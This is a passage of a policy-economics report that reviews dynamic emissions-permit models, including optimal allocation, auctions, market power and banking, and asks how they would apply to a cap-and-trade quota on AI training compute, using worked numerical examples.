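Under a static allocation, the regulator would instead fix the total at the start, at 7.94 billion allowances, and never change it. Expected emissions would be the same, but d*M* would be zero and every shock would move the price. Suppose each sector unexpectedly emits an extra 10 million tonnes:

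| Time left when the shock hits | Rise in price | Share of the shock that firms abate by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | €0.003 | 99.99% |
| 1 year | €0.02 | 99.9% |
| 1 month | €0.20 | 99% |
| 1 day | €4.89 | 80% |
| None | €25.00 | 0% |

The price is 7,501 times (1 + 2λη*T*) as sensitive at the end as at the start. Almost all of that increase comes in the last few weeks.

The one-day row also shows a weakness of the model. To abate 80% of the shock, each sector would have to cut 8 million tonnes in a day on which it would normally emit less than 1 million, and the cost formula allows this. The formula also allows effort to go negative when the price falls below €25, so that firms save money by emitting more than business as usual. Under the best policy the price stays at €25.11, so neither problem arises, but both affect the comparison with a static allocation.

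The extra cost of the static allocation is

*N*ζ²/(2η) · ln(1 + 2λη*T*),

where ζ² is the yearly variance of the average firm's shock. The slides give each sector shocks of 0.2/√6 billion tonnes a year, with a correlation of 0.81 between any two sectors, so ζ is about 75 million tonnes. The formula then gives €0.25 billion, or 0.5% of the total cost. On these numbers, all that careful tracking of shocks saves very little.

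The saving depends heavily on η, for which the slides take a value based on the economist Christian Gollier's work. With less flexible firms, and everything else as before:

| Flexibility η | Constant price | Cost of best policy | Extra cost of static allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁸ | €25.11 | €50.9 billion | €0.25 billion (0.5%) |
| 10⁸ | €25.67 | €51.5 billion | €1.2 billion (2.3%) |
| 10⁷ | €31.67 | €57.9 billion | €8.1 billion (14%) |
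| 10⁶ | €91.67 | €126.8 billion | €43.8 billion (35%) |

According to Aïd and Biagini's preprint, dynamic allocation is beneficial only when adjustment costs, uncertainty and common shocks are all present. The need for common shocks holds strictly only when there are so many firms that their separate shocks cancel out. In a market with only a few firms, one firm's shock can move the price for everyone. With six sectors and no common shocks, the extra cost of a static allocation would still be about €50 million, a fifth of the original figure.

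### The target holds only on average

The optimal policy delivers a 20% cut only in expectation. The regulator issues a new allowance for every unexpected tonne of emissions and firms don't change their effort, so all the unexpected emissions end up in the atmosphere.

In the five-year example, expected emissions are 8 billion tonnes with a standard deviation of 1 billion, half the intended cut. Emissions have a 16% chance of exceeding 9 billion tonnes and a 2% chance of exceeding the 10 billion expected with no policy. Under the static allocation, the standard deviation is only 12 million tonnes. That figure is too low because it assumes impossibly fast abatement at the end, but a fixed total would still control emissions far better.

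The best policy is cheapest because the regulator's cost includes a penalty on the final account balance, which doesn't change when a new allowance covers an unexpected tonne. The damage from that tonne enters the calculation only through the limit on expected emissions. The suggestion that the penalty represents environmental damage is therefore hard to accept, because a tonne does the same damage whether or not an allowance covers it.

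This omission changes the ranking only if the damage from one more tonne rises steeply enough with total emissions. In the five-year example, the static allocation becomes the better of the two if this marginal damage rises by more than about €0.50 a tonne for every extra billion tonnes. If marginal damage is constant, as it roughly is for a few years of carbon emissions, uncertainty about the total does not raise average damage and the original ranking stands. This is a version of the old choice between controlling prices and controlling quantities. A policy that allows every surge would be a poor choice for a regulator who fears that harm rises sharply beyond some level.

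### Comparison with a reserve and a tax

The preprint also compares four policies in simulations over ten years, again with six sectors, about 2 billion tonnes a year and a 20% cut. The best dynamic policy starts with a debt of around 5 billion tonnes, while the static policy issues about 15 billion allowances at the start. Both reach nearly the same reduction, but under the static policy the price and abatement swing widely near the end.

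The third policy is a simplified version of the EU's Market Stability Reserve, which withdraws allowances when firms hold many and releases them when firms hold few. The regulator draws a straight line from the opening balance to the intended final balance, then adds or removes allowances at a rate proportional to the gap between the average account balance and that line. This costs less than the static allocation because it keeps accounts close to their best path. It may also be more realistic than tracking every shock, because a regulator can observe balances. When firms are flexible, all three allowance policies cost about the same.

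The fourth policy is a tax on every tonne emitted. The right tax rate is exactly the constant price from the best allowance policy, so firms abate and emit the same amounts under either policy after every shock. The tax appears to cost roughly ten times as much as the other policies because the comparison counts tax payments as a social cost, even though the government receives the money and can spend it or return it.

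With the five-year parameters, a tax of €25.11 per tonne on 8 billion tonnes raises €201 billion. Adding €50 billion of abatement brings the total cost to €251 billion, compared with €50.9 billion for the best allowance policy. Without the tax payments, the tax costs €50.1 billion, slightly less than the allowances because it has no final penalty. The headline comparison therefore favours allowances only because it counts tax payments as a cost, and the same accounting would make an allowance auction look far more expensive too. If a regulator wants a constant price and is content to let the quantity vary, a tax achieves this without anyone having to estimate shocks.

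### When the date of issue doesn't matter

Neither the price nor effort depends on when the regulator issues allowances, as long as the expected total *M* stays the same at every moment. In the five-year example, the price would follow the same path whether the regulator issued all 7.94 billion static allowances on the first day, 1.59 billion each year, or all of them on the last day.

The same is true in the 2024 slides' version of the model, where firms can also cut production, because the price again depends only on the expected total. Both versions let firms borrow allowances without limit. If the allowances arrived on the last day, firms would by then have run up an overdraft of nearly 8 billion tonnes. Without borrowing, they would have to shut down until that day. Most real programmes forbid or restrict borrowing, so issuing allowances late can raise the price even if the total doesn't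 change.

Where the condition holds, a regulator could skip the opening debt and issue 1.59 billion allowances a year, adjusted for shocks, instead of covering the full 2 billion of expected emissions. Postponing an issue without changing the total also wouldn't change the price.

Today's allowance price depends more on the total firms expect to be issued than on when the allowances arrive. If firms trust a promise of extra allowances in four years, the price falls today by as much as if the regulator issued them now. If firms doubt the promise, they expect a smaller total, and the price falls by less. The model assumes that the regulator announces a rule and keeps to it, even when the rule requires taking allowances away from firms in a recession.

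### How far the constant-price result extends

Aïd and Biagini also consider a more realistic penalty, in which firms pay a fixed amount per tonne beyond a limit and nothing if they comply. They can't solve this case with an explicit formula, but the price is still a martingale and the best allocations still remove its volatility.

They also argue, more loosely, that risk-averse firms would behave the same way. This is convincing when the regulator compensates each firm for its own shocks, since the firm then faces no risk. It is doubtful under a static allocation, because a risk-averse firm would pay extra for allowances as insurance against a surge in its emissions, and the price would no longer be a simple forecast of the penalty.

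The result also holds when firms can abate by producing less. *Emission impossible* (Aïd, Arduca and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator who weighs emissions against inflation, because higher allowance prices make goods more expensive. In the version in the 2024 slides, the best price is still constant, although the regulator chooses its level differently. This extension matters for any industry in which firms comply mainly by producing less.

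### Auctions and many competing firms

A regulator might be able to track each firm if there are only a handful, but not if there are thousands, so researchers often turn to mean-field models. These replace a large number of firms with one representative firm that responds to the average of all the others. Shocks specific to individual firms cancel out in that average, so only common shocks remain.

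In *A Mean Field Game approach for pollution regulation of competitive firms*, Del Sarto, Leocata and Livieri (2024) use such a model to study firms that sell similar products. Each firm's selling price falls with its own output and with average output, and a parameter sets how closely the products compete. Firms can cut output, abate or trade allowances, but the regulator's allocation is given. They find that, at some levels of stringency, pollution limits help competing firms cut output together, which raises their prices. The limits don't help a monopolist in this way because it has no rivals to coordinate with. A cap could therefore help competitors restrict output together, which competition law would stop them from agreeing to do.

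Bonesini and Lanaro (2026), in *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism*, add a regulator who chooses how many allowances to auction at each moment. They consider this closer to how the European market works than direct allocation to each firm. Their regulator aims for high profits for firms, minus a penalty equal to the square of the gap between average emissions and a target. An unexpected surge in emissions is therefore penalized in itself, which it isn't in Aïd and Biagini's model.

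The regulator in the auction model can issue allowances but can't withdraw them, which Bonesini and Lanaro consider economically natural. Their explicit formula for the best auction volume doesn't impose this restriction, so it applies as it stands only when it gives a positive amount. They also have to add a cost for issuing allowances, because the regulator would otherwise support production too much.

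A ban on withdrawals would clash with the constant-price policy, which requires removing allowances after bad economic news. The clash is more serious when the regulator adjusts supply more often. In the five-year example, the regulator would issue 1.59 billion allowances in an average year, with a standard deviation of 0.45 billion. The chance of needing a net withdrawal in a given year is about 0.02%, because the regulator can nearly always respond to a recession by issuing less. If it adjusted supply every month, it would need to withdraw allowances in about 15% of months. Adjusting supply annually would avoid most of the problem, though firms would then face some price volatility within each year.

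The date of issue can still matter in the auction model, because firms pay a trading cost of *c* times the square of the amount they buy. Auctioning one more allowance per firm at a given moment therefore lowers the price at that moment by 2*c*, in addition to any price effect from changing the expected total. So selling a year's supply in one afternoon would be a bad idea, even if firms could borrow freely.

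### Adjusting only when the market leaves a band

A regulator can't realistically react to every shock if each change in supply has a cost. *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (Aïd, Cannerozzi and Ferrari, 2026) models a regulator who dislikes large or volatile stocks of allowances, wants the stock near a target and incurs a cost for each intervention. The best policy is to do nothing while the stock is inside a band, issue just enough allowances to stop it falling below the band, and withdraw just enough to stop it rising above.

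The economy in the model switches between expansion and contraction, so the full solution has four thresholds, an upper and a lower one for each state. The width of the band depends mainly on the volatility of the stock and little on how often crises occur or how long they last. A simpler rule, with one pair of thresholds for both states, does nearly as well, changing the shortage of allowances by less than 1.8% and the volume of intervention by less than 0.6%. With numbers for the European market, the thresholds are of the same order of magnitude as the EU's own thresholds of 400 million and 833 million allowances.

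This is encouraging for regulators, who may not need to diagnose a recession before acting. But the model treats the stock as draining at a given rate, and leaves out the price and firms' decisions about abatement. It shows how to keep the stock within bounds at low cost, but not whether those bounds would give the cheapest or safest path of emissions. The target comes from outside the model, as in Aïd and Biagini's.

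### Assumptions to test for compute

| Assumption in the permit models | What it does for the result | What to ask about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only expected total use has to meet the target | Lets the regulator cover every shock with new allowances | Would an unexpected surge in training be especially harmful? |
| Marginal abatement cost is known, stable and rises in a straight line | Makes steady effort cheapest | Does the value of a training run stay stable as rivals and technology advance? |
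| The business-as-usual trend is known, and shocks don't grow with it | Lets the regulator plan the average issue | Can anyone forecast use that has been growing several-fold a year? |
| The regulator can tell shocks from effort | Preserves the reward for abating | Could it tell a fall in demand from deliberate restraint? |
| Firms take the price as given | Makes one price reflect everyone's marginal cost | What if a few developers hold most of the quota? |
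| Firms can borrow freely and there is no interest rate | Makes the date of issue irrelevant and the price flat | Is it safe to let a developer train now and repay later? |
| The regulator can withdraw allowances, and firms believe its promises | Keeps the price constant after bad news | Could it take back quota that a developer has built its plans around? |
| Each unit does the same harm, and all use falls under the cap | Makes the total number of allowances a good measure of harm | What if algorithms improve, or training moves outside the rules? |

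## Does the constant-effort result hold when the regulated good is training compute?

The constant-effort result mostly does not hold for training compute. A constant allowance price may still be the cheapest way to cut total training compute, but constant effort would put the deepest cuts in the first year, when models are least capable. Total compute is also a poor measure of danger if the danger comes from the largest models, because trading allows the whole cap to be used in one training run. The permit models also assume that no firm can influence the price, but a few developers would dominate a market in frontier compute.

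### Applying the result literally

Suppose developers would use 100 units of training compute in the first year, 250 in the second and 625 in the third. This 2.5-fold annual growth is about how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from the research group Epoch AI. A regulator who wants to cut the three-year total of 975 units by 20% must remove 195. The calculations that follow are new and illustrative, since nobody has measured how much it costs AI developers to use less compute.

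Constant effort removes 65 units a year, which leaves use at 35, 185 and 560 units in years one, two and three. Those are cuts of 65%, 26% and 10%.

Aïd and Biagini's permit model can accommodate growth in business as usual, because its trend can change over time. But their cost formula makes removing 65 units equally expensive every year, which is implausible for compute. In the first year, developers would have to cancel most of their training, including work they value highly, while in the third they could meet the cut by dropping the least valuable tenth.

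If developers' flexibility, η, instead grows in proportion to their business-as-usual use, the best price *P* is still constant, for the same reason as before. Effort is still η(*P* − *h*), so it grows with η, and developers keep their use 20% below business as usual every year. The table compares these two paths with one that starts at 100 and limits growth to about 2.16-fold a year. All three use 780 units in total.

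| Path | Use in years 1, 2 and 3 | Delay in months | Cost, fixed flexibility | Cost, growing flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort | 35, 185, 560 | 14, 4, 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 80, 200, 500 | 3, 3, 3 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Slower steady growth | 100, 216, 464 | 0, 2, 4 | 2.13 | 1.18 |

The delay is how far each year's use lags behind business as usual. Costs are relative to the cheapest path in each column and leave out the part that is the same for every path.

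Constant effort becomes impossible if compute use grows faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the whole industry grew at that rate, it would use 100, 400 and 1,600 units in three successive years. Cutting the total by 20% with constant effort would mean removing 140 units every year, but developers would use only 100 in the first year.

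Constant effort suits a stock pollutant, for which early cuts do at least as much good as later ones. For training compute, it delays models by 14 months when they are weakest but six weeks when they are strongest, which is poorly timed if danger grows with the newest models. Slower steady growth in compute gives shorter delays early and longer ones later, and it costs only 18% more than the cheapest path if flexibility grows with the industry.

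### Three accounts of harm

If harm depends on total compute, every unit counts equally and a cap on the total is enough. AI's electricity use roughly tracks total compute, and so does some of its research progress, because developers learn a great deal from work other than their final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because they use the chips more fully.

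These figures also give some support for early cuts. Skipping experiments in the first year could slow everything developers do later, and the table's delay column doesn't include that effect.

Harm may instead depend on the size of the largest single training run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, support this view with evidence that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute rises, and that its capabilities tend to improve as its errors fall. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people also rely on them more, so their failures do more harm. Heim and Koessler nevertheless call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They would count only the main training run, which simplifies measurement but leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning. They cite estimates that such improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in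 training compute. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), risks also increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it.

The important event may instead be the first time any developer creates a dangerous capability, such as the ability to plan a serious cyberattack. Others soon catch up. Epoch AI estimates that in October 2026 the best model anyone could download was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI expected any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year. On this account, a unit of compute does little harm while every model is far from having the dangerous capability, and a great deal of harm when it gives a model that capability for the first time. Once the capability has spread, further restraint does little to contain it.

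The three paths in the table can then have different results. Suppose the largest run each year uses a tenth of that year's compute, and the dangerous capability appears when a run reaches 55 units. Under constant effort, the largest run in the third year uses 56 units, so a developer crosses the threshold. Equal percentage cuts keep that run to 50 units and slower steady growth keeps it to 46, so no developer crosses the threshold on either path.

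No one has established which account is right, and each probably holds for some kinds of harm. But run size and capability are linked strongly enough that a regulator worried about dangerous models shouldn't control only total compute.

### When one developer buys the whole cap

Suppose the cap is 100 units and ten developers each train one model with 10 units. If one of them instead buys the others' allowances and trains one model with 100 units, total compute is the same.

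| What harm depends on | Ten runs of 10 | One run of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 100 |
| The square of each run's size, added up | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Whether any run exceeds 50 | No harm | Harm |

If the training compute of leading models keeps growing about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If one developer could buy enough quotas from others to train a model with ten times the compute, trade could therefore bring forward a model that would otherwise be 20 months away.

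Spreading compute across ten developers also carries risk, because any of them could make a serious mistake. If each small run has an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%. The single large run is worse only if its own risk is above 18%, about nine times that of a small run. So concentrating compute raises the overall risk when danger grows faster than run size, with a threshold between 10 and 100 units as an extreme case. It can lower the overall risk when danger grows more slowly. Heim and Koessler describe the uncertainty about risk at different levels of compute as high, so either case is hard to rule out.

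### Limits per run and risk weights

A limit on the size of each run prevents the worst concentration. If the cap is 100 units and no run may exceed 20, a developer who buys the whole cap can train five 20-unit models but not one 100-unit model. Developers can still trade allowances for experiments and smaller runs, but they lose the gains from trades whose only purpose is a run above the limit.

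Those lost gains to buyers and sellers may not be losses to society. A carbon trade saves money without changing total harm, so the saving benefits society. A compute trade may increase harm, and neither the buyer nor the seller is charged for it. If a developer makes $50 million more from allowances than the sellers would have, but the larger run adds $80 million of expected harm, blocking the trade is worthwhile. But a fixed limit would also block the trade if the added harm were only $10 million, even though the trade would then benefit society.

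A risk weight would let such a trade go ahead at a higher price. The regulator could require *s*²/10 allowances for a run of *s* units, with a minimum of one allowance per unit. A run of 10 would then need 10 allowances, a run of 20 would need 40, and a run of 100 would need 1,000. A developer who bought all 100 allowances could train a model with only about 32 units. The last unit in a run of 20 would cost four times the allowance price, so developers would make a run that large only if they valued it highly. If harm rises with the square of run size, a fixed number of allowances fixes the total expected harm.

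Christoph's proposed multiplier depends on a developer's safeguards instead, so one allowance covers more compute for a careful developer than for a careless one. The careful developer can therefore pay more for each allowance, and trade moves compute towards safer developers. But the multiplier doesn't stop a careful developer from buying enough allowances for a run far larger than anyone knows how to handle. A regulator could multiply the two weights together, though this would make the rule more complicated and give it two uncertain numbers.

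Size weights are best when harm rises gradually with the size of a run. They are less suitable when harm jumps at a threshold, because a developer who expects enough profit will pay to cross it. A fixed limit on run size is better in that case, provided the regulator has some idea where the threshold is. Both also need a cap on total compute, since a limit on final runs alone would leave most research compute uncontrolled. And both need a rule against splitting one run into several. If a developer trains a model to the limit and resumes a month later, the regulator should count the two as one run.

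### Training runs come in lumps

Trade can equalise marginal costs only if firms can adjust in small steps. Moreno-Bromberg and Taschini (2018), in *Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption*, treat allowances as infinitely divisible because firms receive a very large number of them. In their model, though, a firm can adopt cleaner technology only once and can't reverse the decision. A compute quota would similarly combine allowances that each cover a tiny amount of work with a few decisions that each need an enormous number of allowances.

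Suppose two developers have 60 units of compute quota each. Each could use 100 units for a training run worth $1,000 million, or any amount for experiments worth $2 million a unit. If one sells 40 units to the other, their projects are worth $1,040 million in total, compared with $240 million without trade. Yet no market price balances supply and demand. Below $10 million a unit, both developers want the large run, so they demand at least 200 units. Above $10 million, demand is zero. At $10 million, demand can be 0, 100 or 200 units, but not the 120 available.

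The two can still bargain, and any price between $2 million and $22 million a unit leaves both better off. An auction could also accept all-or-nothing bids for blocks. But the regulator can't hold the price constant if no single price clears the market. All-or-nothing demands would roughly average out across hundreds of firms, as they do for power stations, but with five developers, one cancelled run could swing the price.

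Training runs are less lumpy before they start, when a developer can usually plan a slightly smaller run and expect a slightly less capable model. A small cut sharply reduces the model's value only if the model has to beat a rival's, or if the developer has already committed chips and staff to a particular design. Experiments are also easier to adjust, and together with other preparatory work they take most of the research compute that Denain and Wu examined, so developers could trade experimental compute smoothly around a few large runs. Lumpiness therefore matters more for a quota on high-stakes runs alone, as in Christoph's design, than for one that covers all research and training.

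The regulator should also let developers secure the full block of allowances for a training run before they begin it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and that runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027. A developer who received allowances month by month could be halfway through such a run when the price rose or the regulator cut the supply. Annual compliance dates would also fall during many runs.

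### Can developers move the price?

In the permit models that produce the constant-effort result, no firm exploits its influence on the permit price. Aïd and Biagini leave imperfect competition to future research, and even the 2026 auction model by Bonesini and Lanaro assumes that firms take the price as given.

Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 make the constant-effort result hard to defend for compute. The estimates cover research, training and inference, and are measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

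| Developer | Compute used, H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

If a market covered only these companies and gave them allowances in proportion to use, the top four would hold 90%. In the American sulphur market, the top four received 43% of the permits for 1995–99 (Montero 2009, *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*). A wider compute market would be less concentrated, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Concentration also depends on whether the quota applies to the users of chips or their owners. Five cloud and technology companies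 owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed what one large firm would do in a permit market. In Montero's version of the model, the large firm trades with many small ones that take the price as given. Each extra permit it sells lowers the price of all the permits it sells. It therefore stops selling when

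*c* = *p* − *sx*,

where *c* is its own marginal cost of abatement, *p* is the permit price, *x* is the number it sells and *s* is how far the price falls for each extra permit sold. If the firm is a buyer, *x* is negative and *c* is above the price. Only when *x* is zero does its marginal cost equal everyone else's.

Suppose that without a cap, a leading developer would use 100 units of compute and a group of small developers would together use another 100. The cap is 100 units in total, and each side's marginal cost of cutting compute, in dollars, equals the number of units it cuts.

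| Leader's free quota | Leader's trade | Price | Leader's use | Others' use | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sells 33 | $67 | 67 | 33 | $2,778 |
| 50 | None | $50 | 50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 0 | Buys 33 | $33 | 33 | 67 | $2,778 |

A leader that starts with too much quota sells too little of it, which raises the price and leaves the leader using more compute than is efficient. A leader that starts with too little quota buys less than it should, to keep the price down. The starting allocation therefore affects who trains as well as who pays, whereas in a competitive market it would affect only who pays.

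The regulator could remove the problem by giving the leader exactly 50, but would need to know every firm's costs to find that number. Montero adds that a large seller's power grows when firms can save permits. In one of his examples, a firm that starts with all the saved permits pushes the opening price 55% above the competitive level and raises total costs by 28%. A large buyer in the same position raises costs by only 7%, because the other firms know it will have to buy more later and refuse to sell cheaply now.

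Theory is less useful when all the firms are large. In models with a few large firms and many small ones, trade almost vanishes as the small firms disappear, a result Montero considers unreasonable. Models without small firms can have many outcomes, including the competitive one. A market of five AI developers would have only large firms, so nobody can predict with much confidence how far its price would be from the competitive price.

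### Hoarding quota to exclude rivals

A developer may also buy quota to keep it from competitors. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, extended Hahn's analysis to firms that also compete for customers. Such a firm has a reason to sell fewer permits, or buy more, because higher permit prices raise its rivals' costs.

Montero doubts that this changes trading much. In his numerical example, the large firm raises its product price by producing less, so it needs fewer permits, and the two effects cancel out. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer trying to build the best model has no such reason to train less, unlike a power company with market power, which profits by generating less electricity.

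When a competitive model requires a minimum amount of compute, excluding rivals can also become cheaper. Suppose the minimum is 30 units out of a cap of 100. The leader has 30 and two rivals have 35 each. If all three train, each earns $200 million, but the leader would earn $1 billion alone. By buying 41 units, the leader leaves its rivals with a total of 29, too few for one competitive model. The leader gains $800 million and the rivals lose $400 million, so it can pay them enough to sell. If the leader leaves the extra quota unused, total compute falls, which a regulator might welcome, but the leader could instead use all 71 units for one training run.

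The evidence on market power in pollution markets is mixed. Montero reports two studies that found no sign of it in the sulphur market, despite the market's large firms, though neither study directly compared prices with marginal costs. Another study found that electricity companies in California's nitrogen oxides market used high permit prices to justify higher power bids in 2000 and 2001. Montero considers that case very specific to California. Neither market had anything resembling a race to build the most capable product.

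### Holding limits, auctions and reserves

A holding limit caps the share of allowances that one developer can own. In the exclusion example, a limit of 35 units would stop the leader from buying the 41 it needs. It would also keep any single run to 35 units, which would reduce some of the danger from concentrated compute. But a 25% limit would bind OpenAI and Google DeepMind if the market covered only the five developers in the table. At 20%, each of the five would have to hold exactly a fifth, and no trade could take place. A percentage limit also allows larger runs whenever the cap rises, so it can't replace a limit on run size. The regulator would need to count the holdings of partners and subsidiaries together.

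*Carbon Pricing and Resale in Emission Trading Systems* (2024) explains that auctions send permits to the firms that value them most and reveal a price. With an auction, the regulator also doesn't have to guess the right free allocation. But large bidders in an ordinary auction with one price for all can understate their demand to lower that price. Montero shows that a large firm may do better by skipping the auction and buying permits from the winners afterwards.

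His own design fixes this with rebates. Each firm pays only the cost that its permits impose on the other bidders and gets the rest of the auction price back, so its best strategy is to bid honestly. The method doesn't need many firms. In a calculation for five polluters on a Chilean river, it cuts their total costs from $11.7 million a year under a uniform standard to $6.2 million, including what they pay for permits.

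That auction still wouldn't stop a developer from buying quotas to keep rivals out. In Montero's auction, bids reflect each firm's own abatement costs, but an AI developer's bid could include the profit from excluding rivals. In the example above, the leader would pay $400 million for the harm to its rivals and still come out $400 million ahead. That payment wouldn't cover the harm to customers who wanted a choice of models or to anyone endangered by the larger run, because they wouldn't be bidding.

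A reserve for entrants sets aside some quota for new developers. To create a serious competitor, it must be large enough for a competitive training run. That is 30 units in the example, a big share of the cap to take from everyone else. A reserve of 5 units would still help start-ups that build smaller models. The regulator would have to stop entrants from reselling their quota, since the leader would probably outbid everyone else for it.

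All these remedies except the auction tend to keep more developers in the market, and some people would prefer fewer. A regulator can inspect a few companies closely, and Heim and Koessler warn that oversight becomes more expensive as more actors fall within a compute threshold. Fewer rivals might also feel less pressure to rush. These are good reasons not to divide the quota among fifty frontier developers, but they do little to justify letting five become one, since five are already few enough to inspect individually and the last survivor could put the entire cap into one model. A holding limit of around a third, combined with a limit or weight on run size, would keep supervision manageable while leaving some room for trade.

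## Should developers be allowed to save quota for later?

A regulator should let developers carry some quota into the next year, but only if it also limits the size of each training run. Saving steadies the price and lets a cautious developer postpone a run without losing its quota. But it also lets a developer combine several years' quota to train one model much larger than the regulator planned for. Even for pollution permits, economists are less keen on saving than its popularity in real programmes suggests.

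### Why the price rises at the interest rate

Aïd and Biagini's price is constant only because their model has no interest rate. *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) analyses firms that bank and borrow allowances freely and discount future costs. In that case the price rises at the rate of interest, as Hasegawa and Salant (2015) explain in their survey *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*.

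Suppose the interest rate is 5% and an allowance costs $100 today. If firms expected a price of $110 next year, any of them could borrow $100, buy an allowance, save it and sell it next year for a profit of $5 after repaying the loan. If they expected $102, a firm could sell an allowance today, borrowing it from next year's allocation if necessary. It would earn interest on the $100 and buy the allowance back for a profit of $3. Firms would keep making these trades until the profit disappeared, which happens only when

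*P*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *r*)*P*(*t*),

where *P* is the price and *r* the interest rate.

Firms' marginal abatement cost, which equals the price, rises at the interest rate too. If unregulated emissions and the cost of each level of abatement stay the same from year to year, firms cut more each year, so emissions fall. In a new illustrative example, firms would emit 100 units a year without regulation, and the regulator issues a total of 250 allowances to cover five years. Cutting one more unit costs $2 times the number of units already cut that year.

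| Year | Price | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.49 | 54.8 |
| 2 | $95.01 | 52.5 |
| 3 | $99.76 | 50.1 |
| 4 | $104.75 | 47.6 |
| 5 | $109.99 | 45.0 |

This is the cheapest way for firms to stay within 250 units, though it costs only 0.5% less in present value than emitting 50 units every year. At a higher interest rate, firms would shift more of their emissions to the early years. At 15%, they would start at 63 units and end at 35.

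If the regulator bans borrowing, firms can still buy quota now and save it to sell later, so the price can't be expected to rise faster than the interest rate. But they can sell quota now and buy it back later only if they have some saved. Once their saved quota runs out, the price can rise more slowly than the interest rate.

A rising price also makes a fixed penalty less effective. Lappi, in *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, finds that a firm reports honestly only while the expected penalty for the first unreported unit is at least the permit price. An expected penalty of $100 would deter under-reporting for the first three years in the table but not in the fourth. In Lappi's model, a firm that starts to under-report continues to do so and under-reports by more each year.

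### When the cheapest timing is harmful

The cheapest path for firms is best for society only if the timing of emissions doesn't matter. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, argue that timing does matter for many pollutants. For a flow pollutant, the regulator should discount next year's harm as well as next year's abatement cost, so the discounting cancels out. Firms should therefore cut emissions each year until the last unit cut costs as much as the harm it prevents. If costs and damages don't change, the best cut is the same every year. Firms consider only their own costs, so they put off abatement and emit too much early and too little later.

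In the five-year example, suppose each year's harm in dollars is the square of that year's emissions. At 50 units, the last unit does $100 of harm and would cost $100 to cut, so 50 units a year is best. Unrestricted banking and borrowing save firms about $54 in present value but add about $162 of harm. Both amounts are small compared with total abatement costs of over $11,000, but the loss grows with the interest rate and the length of the programme.

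Kling and Rubin's remedy, "modified banking", applies interest to saved and borrowed permits. At 5%, a firm that saves one permit has 1.05 permits next year, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. Because saved permits grow as fast as money in a bank, firms have no reason to shift emissions between years unless the permit price changes, so the price can stay constant. The regulator still has to issue the right number of permits. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Kling and Rubin warn that the scheme works only if marginal damage rises in a straight line and doesn't shift over time.

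The same reasoning gives an exchange rate for other cases. If one saved permit becomes *E* permits next year, the no-profit condition is *E* × *P*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *r*)*P*(*t*). The regulator wants the price to match the harm from one more unit. If that harm grows at a rate *g* each year, the right exchange rate is

*E* = (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*).

If harm stays constant over time, each saved permit should be worth 1 + *r* permits one period later, as Kling and Rubin propose, where *r* is the interest rate. This exchange rate, *E*, should be 1 if harm grows at the interest rate, which is ordinary banking. If harm grows faster than the interest rate, *E* should be below 1, so a saved permit is worth less than one permit later.

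Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, extend modified banking to pollutants that do harm as a flow, a stock or both. For greenhouse gases, their formula sets the yearly return on saved permits at

*D*/*V* − γ,

where *D* is the harm that one more unit in the atmosphere does this year, *V* is the discounted harm it does from now on, and γ is the rate at which the gas decays. If a unit does $4 of harm this year and $100 altogether, and decays at 1% a year, saved permits should earn 3%. If the gas never decays and all the harm lies far in the future, they should earn nothing.

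To use the formula, the regulator must know the marginal damage at the best level of emissions, and finding that level requires knowing what abatement costs. Leiby and Rubin concede that a regulator who knew all this might prefer to issue the right number of permits each year and forbid banking and borrowing.

### When fixed limits or fixed prices do better

Firms usually know more about their costs than the regulator does, and banking lets them use that knowledge to cut emissions more in years when cuts cost less. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams 2002) compares this advantage with the harm from moving emissions between years. It treats cuts in different years as different goods, which may be good or poor substitutes for each other.

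Let *c* be how steeply the marginal cost of cutting rises and *b* how steeply the marginal benefit of cutting falls. A third number, φ, measures substitutability. It is 1 if only total emissions matter, 0 if the benefit of a cut this year doesn't depend on cuts in other years, and negative if cuts are worth more together. Banking with borrowing beats fixed yearly limits when

*c* > *b*(1 − φ).

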